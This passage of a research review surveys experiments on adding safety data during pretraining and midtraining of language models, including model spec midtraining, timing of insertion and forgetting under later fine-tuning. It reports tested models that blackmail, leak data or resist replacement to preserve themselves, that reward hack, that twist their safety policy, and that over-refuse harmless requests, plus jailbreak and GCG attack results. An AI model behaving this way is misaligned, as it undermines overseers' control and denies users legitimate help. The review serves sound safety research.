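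The researchers would then tune copies of each model with 0, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 safety examples, keeping the total number of tuning examples fixed. Small amounts matter because, when Minder and colleagues varied the share of safety examples from 0% to 60%, resistance to attack improved sharply with the first examples and only modestly beyond 5%.

Let n be the number of safety examples that a model needs to bring its attack success rate below, say, 10%. If narrow data makes tuning harder, then

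n(narrow) / n(ordinary) > 1,

and the size of the ratio would tell developers how much extra tuning data to budget for. The same calculation for the biased and harmful corpora would show which fault matters most. The researchers should also count refusals of harmless requests and repeat the tests after benign fine-tuning.

The choice of test requests matters as much as the choice of corpora, because testing only one kind of request could hide differences in how well tuning works. Shen and colleagues' results suggest that tuning works worst on the kinds of text that were underrepresented in pretraining. A model trained mostly on code might learn to refuse requests for malicious software as quickly as any other model, but take longer to learn to recognise a veiled threat in a conversation.

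The twelve pretraining runs would be affordable, at about $11,000 in total. Tice and colleagues paid about $35,000 for each run of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens. Computing cost grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so training a one-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens would cost around $900. Repeating the ordinary and narrow conditions once each at Tice and colleagues' scale would add about $70,000 and would show whether the ratio changes as models grow.

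## Whether conversations, instructions and stated principles make a better base

Chen, Miao and colleagues also claimed that good coverage of conversation and instruction-following gives later training a better starting point. Such data could help in three ways. Suppose a corpus contains a chat in which a user asks how to get into a former partner's email account. The assistant declines, explains that this would invade the other person's privacy, and offers to help with the user's own account instead. A model can learn from this chat how a dialogue is formatted, a situation where safety matters, and a reason for behaving well that might apply to requests no example covers.

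Some texts supply only the format of a conversation, a situation where safety matters, or a reason for acting safely. For example, a chat about cooking pasta has the format, a news report about stolen passwords covers the situation, and an essay on privacy gives the reason. Most experiments change two or three of these at once, as Maini and colleagues did with SafeLM's refusal conversations, so it is often unclear which one caused a good result.

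### Questions and answers inside web text

In *Instruction Pre-Training*, Cheng, Gu and colleagues (2024) came closest to testing format alone. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to read a passage and write tasks about it, with answers. They ran it on a fifth of a web corpus of about 100 billion tokens. The model wrote 200 million tasks (about 10 billion tokens), and they placed each one after its passage. They then pretrained some new models on this corpus and others on plain web text, using the same number of tokens for both.

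At 500 million parameters, the model pretrained with the tasks averaged 46.6% over nine tests, compared with 45.1% for the ordinary model. Its advantage in later tuning is more relevant here. Both base models scored about 25% on a broad multiple-choice exam, no better than random guessing, but when both received the same instruction tuning, the model pretrained with the tasks quickly pulled ahead and stayed ahead. Cheng and colleagues think it learned faster because the tasks in the two stages were alike.

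This supports the claim about a better starting point only for capability, because the tests measured knowledge and reasoning. A model that learns to follow instructions sooner could also learn to follow harmful ones sooner.

Some developers already put conversations into midtraining to improve capability. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a midtraining mix of public post-training and reasoning data, all formatted with the model's own chat template, which marks where each turn begins and ends. The stated aims were stability and well-structured reasoning.

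### Instructions that label toxic text

Instructions can also carry information about safety. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) cut a corpus into 2,000-token samples, scored each for toxicity with Perspective, and compared two ways of labelling them. MEDA puts a number in front of a sample, either "toxicity: 0.1" or "toxicity: 0.5", while INST puts a sentence there, such as "This is a non-toxic post." They labelled only clearly toxic and clearly harmless samples, leaving about two-thirds or more of the corpus unchanged.

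The researchers put the harmless label in front of each of about 100,000 prompts, generated 25 continuations per prompt, and counted how often at least one was toxic. On average across four models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, INST lowered this rate by 61% and MEDA by 54%, compared with ordinary pretraining. A filter that replaced toxic samples with harmless ones lowered it by 17%. At 8.3 billion parameters, the reductions were 69.5% for INST and 19.6% for the filter.

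The label in the prompt accounted for 54 points of INST's 61-point benefit. Pretraining had taught the model to respond to the label but had changed its default behaviour only a little. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that the model will also produce toxic text if a user asks for it with the matching label.

The gap between INST and MEDA roughly indicates what the instruction format adds, because both methods give the model the same information. The gap is only 7 points, and INST also labelled 31% of the corpus's samples as harmless, against 17% for MEDA. Labelling more samples did not improve MEDA in a smaller trial, so the instruction wording may have helped somewhat.

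Neither MEDA nor INST includes reasons, and the researchers did no safety tuning afterwards. The best later comparison is the 4chan experiment by Li, Chen and colleagues, where both labelling methods did worse than weak steering.

### Conversations that include harmful requests

*Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) measures both safety and capability after midtraining on chat data. The researchers started with 185,000 prompts, of which about a quarter were harmful and the rest covered subjects such as mathematics. For each prompt, the base model itself wrote a structured note on the purpose of the request, the relevant knowledge and the possible consequences of answering, followed by its reasoning and an answer. A larger model discarded poor results. The researchers put the reasoning and answers into chat format, kept the notes as plain text, and trained the base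 model on both, about 200 million tokens in all.

The table shows average attack success rates for three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models. The last two columns show the rates after SFT on general examples that contain no harmful requests.

| Parameters | Base model | After midtraining | Base model plus general SFT | Midtraining plus general SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 30.4% | 8.4% | 26.3% | 11.2% |
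| 4 billion | 34.1% | 6.6% | 13.6% | 7.6% |
| 8 billion | 25.4% | 4.9% | 11.6% | 5.1% |

General ability improved as well. After general SFT, the four-billion-parameter model averaged 74.9% with midtraining and 59.4% without it.

In one of two further trials, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues changed the share of harmful prompts while keeping the total amount of data fixed. When the model was trained on the same format and style of reasoning but no harmful prompts, the attack success rate stayed high. When all the prompts were harmful, the rate fell to zero, but the model refused many harmless requests. The format alone was therefore not enough, and the model needed training on both kinds of request.

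The other trial removed one part of the reasoning at a time. Removing the purpose, the knowledge or the consequences made the model less safe and less capable, and removing either of the last two lowered general ability by more than ten points. Explanations therefore seem to add something beyond the examples.

Documents about well-behaved AIs did not substitute for examples of harmful requests. The researchers midtrained other copies on data from Tice and colleagues, then applied general SFT. These copies complied with harmful requests 28.0%, 14.5% and 18.0% of the time, which was more often than models with no such midtraining, though in some cases only slightly. The answers in their SFT data came from a different model, which may explain some of the gap. But the documents concern an AI's own choices about deception and power, so there was little reason to expect them to improve refusals.

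The most striking result in the study is less reliable. The attack success rate was 22.8% when the researchers used the chat-format reasoning as ordinary SFT data for the four-billion-parameter model, and 7.5% when they used it for midtraining. But both versions trained the same base model on the same text, with no stage in between, so "midtraining" here mainly means a different way of training. For example, it counts errors on every token, including those in the user's prompt. The 22.8% rate is also a poor result for SFT in this study. SFT on a balanced set of about 10,000 examples, with reasoning written by the same base model, reached 10.8%.

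There is little evidence that conversational data makes a model safer. One study with models of up to eight billion parameters shows a benefit when the conversations include harmful requests and careful reasoning about them. Nobody appears to have varied only the amount of ordinary conversation in a pretraining corpus and then measured how well the same safety tuning worked.

### Teaching a model its principles first

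Some developers write a document, called a model spec or constitution, that describes how a model should behave, then fine-tune the model on conversations that follow it. But a set of conversations usually fits several different principles, so the model may learn the wrong one.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with cheese in *Model Spec Midtraining*, a project from Anthropic's fellows programme. If an assistant in the training conversations prefers cream cheese to Brie, the reason could be a liking for affordable things or a liking for American things. The researchers wrote a spec for each explanation and generated documents that discussed it. They trained one copy of the Llama 3.1-8B base model on each set of documents, then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

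The copies learned different values from those conversations. The first preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economics and culture. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly. Since the conversations were the same, only the explanation in the earlier documents could have caused the difference.

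Baines and colleagues repeated the cheese experiment on six models and got less consistent results. They wanted to know whether documents change what a model learns from the conversations, or simply make it more pro-American or more thrifty by themselves. If T is how strongly a model shows the value, the first explanation requires

T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither) > 0.

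The left side is positive when the documents and the conversations together do more than the sum of their separate effects. Of the twelve cases, covering two values in each of six models, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five could have been zero. Llama, the model in the original demonstration, scored +0.16 for the American value and −0.04 for affordability. Each condition had only one training run, so some of this variation may be noise.

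### From cheese to blackmail

In their more important experiment, which tested safety, Li, Wichers and colleagues put a model in charge of a company's email, where it discovered that it might soon be replaced. It could try to prevent this by, for example, leaking company data or endangering an employee. They wrote a spec about self-preservation, which explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained two models on 41 million tokens of documents about the spec, then fine-tuned them on short conversations that followed it. None of those conversations involved tools or a threat of replacement.

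The table gives the average misalignment rate. The fine-tuning examples included written reasoning about the spec, a method based on one that OpenAI researchers proposed.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None of the added training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning only | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Training on documents without fine-tuning fell far short of these results. Training on documents first and then fine-tuning on examples worked better, even when the examples left out the reasoning, than fine-tuning alone on examples that included it.

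The documents also reduced the amount of fine-tuning the models needed. The fine-tuning sets ranged from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. With the documents, Qwen2.5 did about as well as it would have without them on 40 times as many examples. For Qwen3, the documents reduced the number of examples needed by a factor of about 60 without written reasoning and 10 with it. This is the most direct evidence in the field that earlier training can reduce the need for fine-tuning.

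The advantage could disappear, though, with the largest amounts of fine-tuning data. Qwen3 fine-tuned on many examples with reasoning reached nearly zero misalignment whether or not it had trained on the documents. A developer with plenty of good examples might then gain nothing from the documents. But the test may have become too easy to show a remaining difference, and Li, Wichers and colleagues call for harder ones.

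Two details limit what this experiment shows about base models. The researchers added the documents to Qwen models that had already been through post-training, so the result shows that documents can prepare a model for more tuning, at whatever stage they are added. The spec also addressed the same temptation that the test presents, and its principles were chosen with the test's subject in mind, although the fine-tuning conversations did not resemble the test.

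Baines and colleagues confirmed the main result. Using the released models, they measured misalignment of 48% without the documents and 3% with them for Qwen2.5, and 14% and 11% for Qwen3. The documents therefore helped Qwen3 only a little once the fine-tuning included reasoning. When they replaced 2% of the fine-tuning answers with ones that went against the spec, Qwen2.5's rate rose from 6% to 31%, still far below the 65% for a copy without the documents. When they replaced 20%, the rate reached 67%, about where it had been before any of this training.

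### More rules or better reasons

A spec can cover more situations by adding rules, or it can explain the rules it has. Li, Wichers and colleagues compared these approaches using three specs with the same five core rules. The first only stated the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third instead broke them into many detailed subrules and was as long as the second. They used equal amounts of documents and fine-tuning data for each spec.

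Adding either subrules or explanations to the plain rules reduced misalignment. Both also made the model less likely to misinterpret its own safety policy to justify a harmful act, such as treating a rule about protecting its work as permission to resist replacement. For Qwen2.5, this happened in 20% of cases with plain rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. At equal length, explanations did more than subrules to prevent this failure.

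Kutasov and colleagues reached a similar view from fine-tuning alone, where examples of good conduct helped Claude much more when they also gave the ethical reasons. Explanations may work because a rule alone doesn't state its purpose. A model that has learned the purpose is less able to interpret the rule to suit some other goal.

### Knowing the principles without following them

Models learn what a principle says more easily than they learn to act on it. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind adapted model spec midtraining to Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model, using a short list of good traits. The team trained the model on documents stating that Gemini has these traits, then on conversations that demonstrated them. The tests included users with growing delusions, ethical conflicts at work, and an automated auditor that increased pressure on the model over five turns.

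The model could name the traits far better after midtraining than after fine-tuning alone. But the early midtrained models recited the traits without reliably showing them in conversation. Training on conversations effectively changed behaviour, even in situations unlike those in the training data.

Midtraining was also difficult. The team spent many weeks without a positive result and often saw severe losses of capability. It had more success starting from a model that had only been pretrained, perhaps because midtraining a finished model removed basic chat skills. Those losses could be mistaken for safety, because a model that can no longer use tools cannot use them to do harm, and it may give a made-up reason for not acting that resembles a refusal.

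Anthropic's results are more encouraging. Kutasov and colleagues found that models which could recall more of Claude's constitution tended to answer open questions in line with it and to blackmail less often. But the models gave different answers when asked about Claude's beliefs and their own, so they had not fully identified with the character.

The same study ran a rare test of format with the content held constant. The researchers turned each document about the constitution into a chat in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant replies with the same information. Models trained on the documents recalled facts better and made up fewer false ones than models trained on the chats, but the difference was smaller on open questions about values. The researchers suggest that models get most of their knowledge from documents, and that a chat full of unfamiliar claims may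 teach a model that the assistant makes things up. Conversation seems to be the weaker format, at least for teaching principles.

Fine-tuning on examples that show only some of a spec's principles may also weaken the others. Baines and colleagues wrote documents about a fictional programming language, "Python 4", with eight unusual rules, then fine-tuned models on code that demonstrated four. In the largest model, use of the other four rules fell from 75% before fine-tuning to 50% after the larger of two amounts of fine-tuning. The model learned from the examples which rules mattered. Coding conventions are very different from ethics, but a developer who demonstrates only half of a constitution could run into the same problem.

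Training on documents also does not reliably override what a model already associates with a behaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task. Models that learn to do this in RL can become broadly misaligned. Telling the model during training that the exploit is acceptable prevents this, and the paper tested whether training on documents beforehand would have the same effect. The resulting models described reward hacking favourably but still became strongly misaligned after learning it. The documents' effect on later learning was predictable when they introduced a new association, but not when they contradicted an existing one. The cheese demonstration may work as well as it does because its made-up reason for liking cream cheese doesn't contradict an existing association.

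### Variety in the training data

Training a model on good principles can produce bad behavior if the examples are too narrow. In an early attempt, Google DeepMind wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Each training example was sensible by itself, but so many contained a clarifying question that the model began asking one in reply to "What is 1+1?" The team then built a process to search synthetic data for patterns like this. Filtering out answers that opened by validating the user's feelings reduced such openings from 26% to 20% of the model's answers, but did not change its tendency to confirm delusions. Mixing in ordinary fine-tuning data helped protect other skills.

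Kutasov and colleagues found that even superficial variety in safety training can help. They took harmful requests from Claude's chat-based safety training and added longer, more varied instructions and descriptions of software tools the task didn't need. During RL, models trained with these additions improved somewhat faster on tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Although the added tools gave no new reason to behave well, they probably made the training look more like the settings where Claude works as an agent, so its good behaviour in chat carried over more readily.

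Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that act in line with the constitution. Misalignment fell significantly, even though none of the stories were aimed at the test scenarios. Adding about 12,000 stories to a larger set of documents cut misalignment further, by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories showed a character setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation. The researchers don't know whether those psychological details matter or whether any stories about kind AIs would be enough.

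A larger corpus of such documents is not always better. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes documents meant to confine bad behaviour to a specially marked context. Results did not improve steadily as the amount rose from 10 million to 1.8 billion tokens. Documents about unsafe behaviour worked better than documents about harmless topics, which still had some effect.

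### Why OpenAI's stories did so little

OpenAI found that stories about good and bad AIs hardly affected a reasoning model outside multiple-choice questions. That seems to contradict Anthropic's results, but the experiments differ in several ways.

| | OpenAI's stories | Model spec midtraining | Claude's constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Many different AIs, each making one choice | One set of principles and the reasons for it | Claude's principles, plus stories about admirable AIs |
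| Training afterwards | SFT and RL on mathematics, code and reasoning | SFT on conversations that follow the principles | SFT on general chat, and in some runs RL for harmlessness |
| Tests | Seven chat tests and two groups of agent tests | An email agent facing replacement | Mainly blackmail, sabotage and framing |
| Main result | No consistent advantage for good stories in chat or agent tests | 68% to 5% and 54% to 7%, with fine-tuning | Blackmail down from 65% to 19% |

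The amount of text cannot explain the gap, since OpenAI used 340 million tokens and Li, Wichers and colleagues used 41 million. OpenAI's documents also included reasons, since each one explained why the AI had rejected the other option. But those reasons belonged to characters such as "Astra", a monitor in a fictional data centre, and nothing connected them to each other or to the assistant that OpenAI was training. Documents about a spec repeat the same few principles and present them as the model's own. OpenAI says it had not yet tried data about a model's spec or about reasoning over how to comply with it.

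Later tuning is a plausible second cause of OpenAI's weak results. In model spec midtraining, the documents did little until the model saw conversations that put the principles into practice, and OpenAI deliberately left such training out. Its experiment resembles Anthropic's documents-only condition, which also gave weak results. But the missing conversations cannot be the full explanation, because Kutasov and colleagues cut the blackmail rate with documents and stories followed by SFT on general chat, with only a small amount of safety data. OpenAI's models went through much more training on unrelated tasks, which could have weakened the effect of the stories.

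The choice of tests may matter as much as either of these. Anthropic's main tests threaten an AI with replacement or give it a goal it can reach by doing harm. The spec about self-preservation dealt directly with those situations, which may have helped its results. But Claude's constitution does not directly mention the test scenarios, and the stories about admirable AIs did not target them. On OpenAI's blackmail test, the good stories did help, and even the bad ones were better than none. So where the two companies tested the same thing, their findings are closer than they look.

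OpenAI's other tests were much broader and included programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating, and the experiment by Jose and Stastny suggests that documents give little protection in that case. Training models on documents about a spec in OpenAI's setup, with and without later alignment tuning, and then giving them OpenAI's tests would show how much each difference between the studies contributes.

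## When the data is introduced and how long its effect lasts

Anthropic and OpenAI added their documents about AI to models that had finished most or all of pretraining. Maini et al. and Minder et al. added theirs from the start of pretraining. Developers who add the data early must choose it long before anyone can test the finished assistant, so early insertion needs an advantage over late insertion. Supporters of early insertion mainly hope that it makes good behaviour last longer under further training.

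### Starting after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining

Sam and colleagues ran the most direct test of timing. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each and varied when safety material entered the data. The material came from Maini and colleagues and consisted of rewritten web pages, refusal conversations, moral-education articles and harmful passages containing warning tags. One model trained on it from the start. Two others trained only on safe text for the first 20% and 60% of the tokens, respectively, before the safety material was added. A fourth trained on safe text throughout. They also ran a version of the experiment without the tags.

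They tested each model straight after pretraining, then after SFT that included refusals, and then after further training on a set of school mathematics problems. They generated answers with ordinary decoding, which drew each token from the ten most likely candidates, and with SafeBeam, which Maini and colleagues designed. SafeBeam compared the probability the model assigned to a warning tag in each candidate answer and discarded the answers where it was highest. The paper shows attack success rates only as graphs, so the ranking is clearer than the exact differences. The table shows which starting point produced the safest model.

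| Test | Ordinary decoding | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After SFT | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics training | About 20% | 0% |
| Under the automated GCG attack | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

Sam and colleagues conclude that introducing the data earlier is generally better, with the clearest benefit after the mathematics training, but their results support a narrower claim. Introducing the data from the start (0%) worked best with SafeBeam, except under attack, while with ordinary decoding it helped to train on safe text first.

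Sam and colleagues acknowledge that the models also differed in how much safety material they were trained on. Introducing the new data at 60% of training leaves 240 billion tokens of training with it, compared with 600 billion when it is introduced at 0%. The advantage of the earliest start under SafeBeam could therefore come from more training with the tags. The extra training can't explain the results for ordinary decoding, where models with less safety material did better.

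Even the 60% start is earlier than is typical for midtraining, which often adds a few hundred million tokens at the end. All three models also continued to receive safety material until pretraining ended. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the effect of early safety data would last through a long stretch of ordinary pretraining, or how an early start compares with a short burst at the end.

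The second version of the paper adds seven tests of general ability, including trivia and school mathematics, to check whether the safety material weakened the models' other skills. The first version had measured only how the models handled everyday requests. Introducing the safety material early slightly reduced refusals of these requests under ordinary decoding. It slightly increased refusals under SafeBeam, although the answers the models did give were more helpful.

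### Why the best start depends on decoding

SafeBeam works only if the model can predict the warning tag accurately. More training on tagged passages should improve that prediction, which favours introducing them at the start of pretraining (0%). Ordinary decoding doesn't use the tag to choose between answers, so its safety depends on what the model tends to write. Training on tagged harmful passages from the start makes a model better at recognising harm, but also gives it more practice at predicting harmful text. Sam and colleagues suggest that learning from safe text first gives a model a sounder base for the safety material.

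Their study of the models' activations fits this account. They trained probes to separate harmful web passages from safe ones, using 500 of each. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe rates a random harmful passage as more harmful than a random safe one. Guessing gives 0.5. With tags in the data, the model that started at 0% had the highest AUC. Without tags, an earlier start helped only slightly. The trend was similar in the first and middle layers, but the final layer separated the passages best.

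So the model that best distinguished harmful text was not the safest under ordinary decoding. The ability to recognise harm helps a procedure that uses it, but doesn't ensure that the model will refuse. Sam and colleagues don't explain the GCG result, which is puzzling because SafeBeam should have worked best with the model that had learned the tags best.

Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, found a possible reason to train on one kind of data first. They trained tiny two-layer models to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, with four worked examples showing which rule applied. Some models were trained on an even split of the two rules throughout, while for others one rule's share of the data started at 90% and fell steadily to 50%. The researchers then fine-tuned the models to refuse one task but keep doing the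 other.

Models trained on the even mix often refused both tasks early in this fine-tuning, while those trained on the uneven schedule rarely refused the task they were supposed to keep doing. To find out why, the researchers disabled the attention block in the second layer. In the uneven models, accuracy fell to 2% on copying the first symbol but stayed at 99% on copying the last. In the even models, accuracy on both tasks fell to around 50%. Learning the rules at different times had put them in largely separate parts of the network, so fine-tuning could change one with little effect on the other.

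In a second experiment, with an artificial language, models that saw mostly rule-following sentences early in training followed the rules more reliably. This loosely resembles training a language model on safe text first and harmful text later. But only 22 of 100 models trained on the even mix learned the copying tasks well enough to be included, and copying symbols is far simpler than judging whether a request is harmful.

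Timing also seems to matter more for some kinds of behaviour than others. In an early report on their first-person comments, Minder and colleagues found that a model trained with the comments from the start had an average attack success rate of 1.7%, 63% lower than the ordinary model's. Adding the comments late protected refusals at least as well. But they also found that models given the comments late followed the written values less closely and made less aligned choices in moral dilemmas than models given them early, a difference that testing only refusals would have missed.

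### Why harmless training weakens refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known early demonstration in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two chat models that already had safety tuning for one pass on public datasets of ordinary instructions, then gave each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share that got the worst score.

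| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

These models are long out of date, but the two causes Qi and colleagues proposed still matter. One is a conflict between goals. Instruction datasets consist almost entirely of requests that the assistant fulfils, so training on them rewards compliance. The other is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task overwrites what a model learned before, because the old and new tasks use the same parameters.

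A little calculus shows how forgetting can happen even when the new data have nothing to do with safety. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the new task, meaning the direction in which that loss rises fastest. One training step moves the parameters by −ηg, where η is the learning rate. The loss on the safety data then changes by approximately

−η (g_safe · g) + ½ η² gᵀHg,

where g_safe is the gradient of the safety loss and H describes its curvature. If the two tasks pull in opposite directions, the first term raises the safety loss. After thorough safety tuning, g_safe is close to zero and the first term nearly disappears. The second term remains, and it is large if the safety loss rises steeply when the parameters move. Doubling the learning rate quadruples it. Qi and colleagues did find that higher learning rates generally caused more damage, as did smaller batches.

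The curvature term also suggests that developers could reduce forgetting by training a model to a point where small changes to its parameters have less effect. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* reports that adding a short midtraining phase of this kind to an existing one-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model cut forgetting by 31% after later mathematics training. The study concerns skills from pretraining, not refusals. It shows that developers can improve retention late in training by changing something other than the data.

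Qi and colleagues found that refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others, in both models and with every dataset. They suggest that the safety tuning may have covered these subjects less well, or that the pretraining corpora treated the categories unequally. The second explanation would mean that the pretraining mix directly affects the durability of safety training, but they could not test it because neither model's developer had published its corpus.

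### Music, chemistry and instructions

In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) tested whether including some post-training data in pretraining helps models retain what they learn in post-training after further fine-tuning. They pretrained models with 135 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of web text, post-trained them on one subject, such as music, and then fine-tuned them on another, such as chemistry. They also tried general instructions in place of a subject in either post-training or fine-tuning, and repeated the main comparison with one-billion-parameter models. In all experiments, they measured loss on held-out text.

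In one experiment, models saw different amounts of a music dataset during pretraining, from none to all of it. Each model then trained on music until it stopped improving, and by then they all predicted music about equally well. After later training on chemistry, the models that had seen more music in pretraining had forgotten less of it. The largest music set had 300 million tokens, only about 3% of the pretraining corpus.

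The models with early exposure had also seen more music in total, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which every model saw the music data exactly once, divided between the two stages. Putting more of the data in pretraining made the models worse at music right after post-training, but they forgot less during the chemistry training. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues conclude that the best division lies between the extremes. Since retention kept improving as the early share grew, the best division depends on how much further training a developer expects.

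They explain the result with a simple two-layer network. Suppose a feature is useful only for music, and its strength in the network is the product ab, with one factor in each layer. If β is the ideal strength, the loss is ½(ab − β)², and its gradients are

(ab − β)b for a, and (ab − β)a for b.

If both factors are zero, both gradients are zero, and no amount of post-training can create the music feature. The network then has to learn music by changing features it also uses for other subjects, and later training may change those features again. If pretraining includes a little music, the network can build the music feature. Chemistry text doesn't activate that feature, so training on chemistry doesn't change it.

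Real networks start from small random values instead of exact zeros, so post-training can create new features in them. For safety, it matters more whether later training activates the features behind a refusal. Training on mathematics problems probably activates few of them, so early exposure should help in that case. Training on harmful requests and answers activates them directly, and the theory does not guarantee protection against that.

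The results from Li, Tang and colleagues don't fit this prediction. In their study, early exposure helped safety verdicts last under harmful fine-tuning but made little difference under harmless fine-tuning. A habit of judging each passage may work differently from knowledge of a subject.

*Mix Early, Forget Less* also found that models forget less when data for a skill make up a few percent of the pretraining mixture. It covers specialist subjects and instruction tuning, but its methods overlap so much with those of Feng, Ghosal and colleagues that it adds little independent confirmation. Both studies found further gains from dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and from replaying some general text during post-training.

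Neither study measured safety. The closest skill they covered was instruction-following, which a model can retain perfectly while losing its tendency to refuse harmful requests. The finding that applies best to safety is that models can look equal when tested after post-training but differ in what they later retain. Lu and colleagues found the same for refusals, as did Maini and colleagues with SafeLM's training data.

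### When safety data resemble the later training

The content of the safety examples may also affect how long their effect lasts. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, tuned Llama 2 base models on general conversations plus 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples. They chose the examples from a pool of about 7,700 by their similarity to the data for a later task, using the cosine similarity between a model's activations for the two texts. They then trained the models on that task and measured how often the models gave unsafe answers to harmful requests.

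Hsiung and colleagues found that models generally became less safe after further training when their safety examples resembled the new data. In the case the paper highlights, a 13-billion-parameter model later trained to summarise chat conversations gave unsafe answers 80.33% of the time if its safety examples were the most similar to the later data, compared with 70.00% if they were the least similar. The researchers think similar examples tie the model's refusals to a narrow range of text, so further training on that kind of text easily disrupts them.

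Part of this gap probably existed before the summarising task. Before any later training, the larger models gave unsafe answers 16.67% of the time with similar examples and 10.33% with dissimilar ones, averaged over four later tasks. The seven-billion-parameter models give a fairer comparison because they started almost level, at 7.00% and 6.67%. Their gap after the summarising task was only 3.33 points. In one case, after training on 100 harmful examples, the smaller model with similar safety data was slightly safer than the one with dissimilar data.

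The number of safety examples mattered more than which ones were chosen. The larger model's rate after the summarising task was 53.33% with the whole pool, compared with 70.00% with the best selection of 5,000. A developer would therefore gain more by keeping all the examples than by discarding the similar ones.

Hsiung and colleagues varied post-training data, so their results are not direct evidence about the pretraining mixture. They are consistent with the idea that learning lasts longer when later training doesn't affect the same features. But a developer who releases an open-weight model can't know what its users will train it on. Companies that fine-tune models for customers are best placed to use the finding, because they can compare a customer's data with the data used to safety-tune several models and start from the model whose data is least similar.

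### The price of starting early

If a developer already plans to pretrain a model, including safety data from the start adds little to the computing bill. Correcting that data later is more expensive because some or all of the pretraining must be repeated. *Exploring the benefits of alignment pretraining*, a proposal on the research funding site Manifund, puts pretraining for a three-billion-parameter model at about 20 GPU-hours per billion tokens, at $3 per GPU-hour. At those rates, repeating a full run of 500 billion tokens would cost about $30,000. A developer who has saved copies of the model during pretraining can instead return to one of them, add new safety data and finish pretraining from there.

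| Point of insertion | Pretraining to repeat | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| After 20% | 400 billion tokens | $24,000 |
| After 60% | 200 billion tokens | $12,000 |
| After 100% | None | $30 |

One revision to data introduced 20% of the way through pretraining takes about as much compute as 800 revisions to data introduced at the end. The gap grows with the size of the model and its corpus. Each revision also requires new post-training and testing, which take the same amount of work whenever the data is introduced.

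Adding data late also works well in some tests. Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples at the very end of training did as well on their questions as adding them throughout. Adding data during fine-tuning can help too. According to *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, mixing as little as 1% of pretraining data into fine-tuning stops a model from forgetting what it learned in pretraining. Mixing in safety examples only partly preserves safety. When Qi and colleagues added 250 safety examples to the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers fell from 31.8% to 21.8%, still far above the 5.5% before fine-tuning, and using 1,000 examples did no better.

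Reminders work only if whoever trains the model includes them. A company that hosts its own model can require them and repeat its safety tests after every change. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither, so a lasting effect matters much more to that developer, which strengthens the case for introducing the data early.

A small safety dataset limits how much a developer can add early, because giving it a larger share of the training data means repeating it more. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) studies this trade-off for specialist subjects. It splits the loss on new text into the training loss, which falls as pretraining continues, and the gap between the two losses, which grows as the model overfits repeated data. Developers can estimate both parts from a few small runs and find the share at which more repetition starts to hurt. The study recommends adding specialist data as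 early as possible, and notes that developers who only fine-tune need a larger model to do equally well, which costs more to run.

Mistakes in early data can also have lasting effects. *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that if early documents gave a model a paranoid character, that character might persist through post-training just as a good one would. Its author accepts that the evidence is weak. But the concern follows from the main argument for introducing data early, because if doing so makes data harder to override, that includes badly chosen data.

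Developers could limit this risk by trying new material late in training, then including it in the next pretraining run if it works. But this approach would miss some useful data. Minder and colleagues' comments did not shift a model's value priorities when added late, so a developer who tried them only at the end could have underestimated their effect.

The Manifund proposal would test timing more cleanly than any experiment so far. The researchers plan to give copies of a model the same safety training after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of pretraining, then finish pretraining on ordinary text. Every copy would get the same amount of safety data, unlike the models that Sam and colleagues trained. In the copy that gets it earliest, the effect would have to last through 400 billion tokens of other text.
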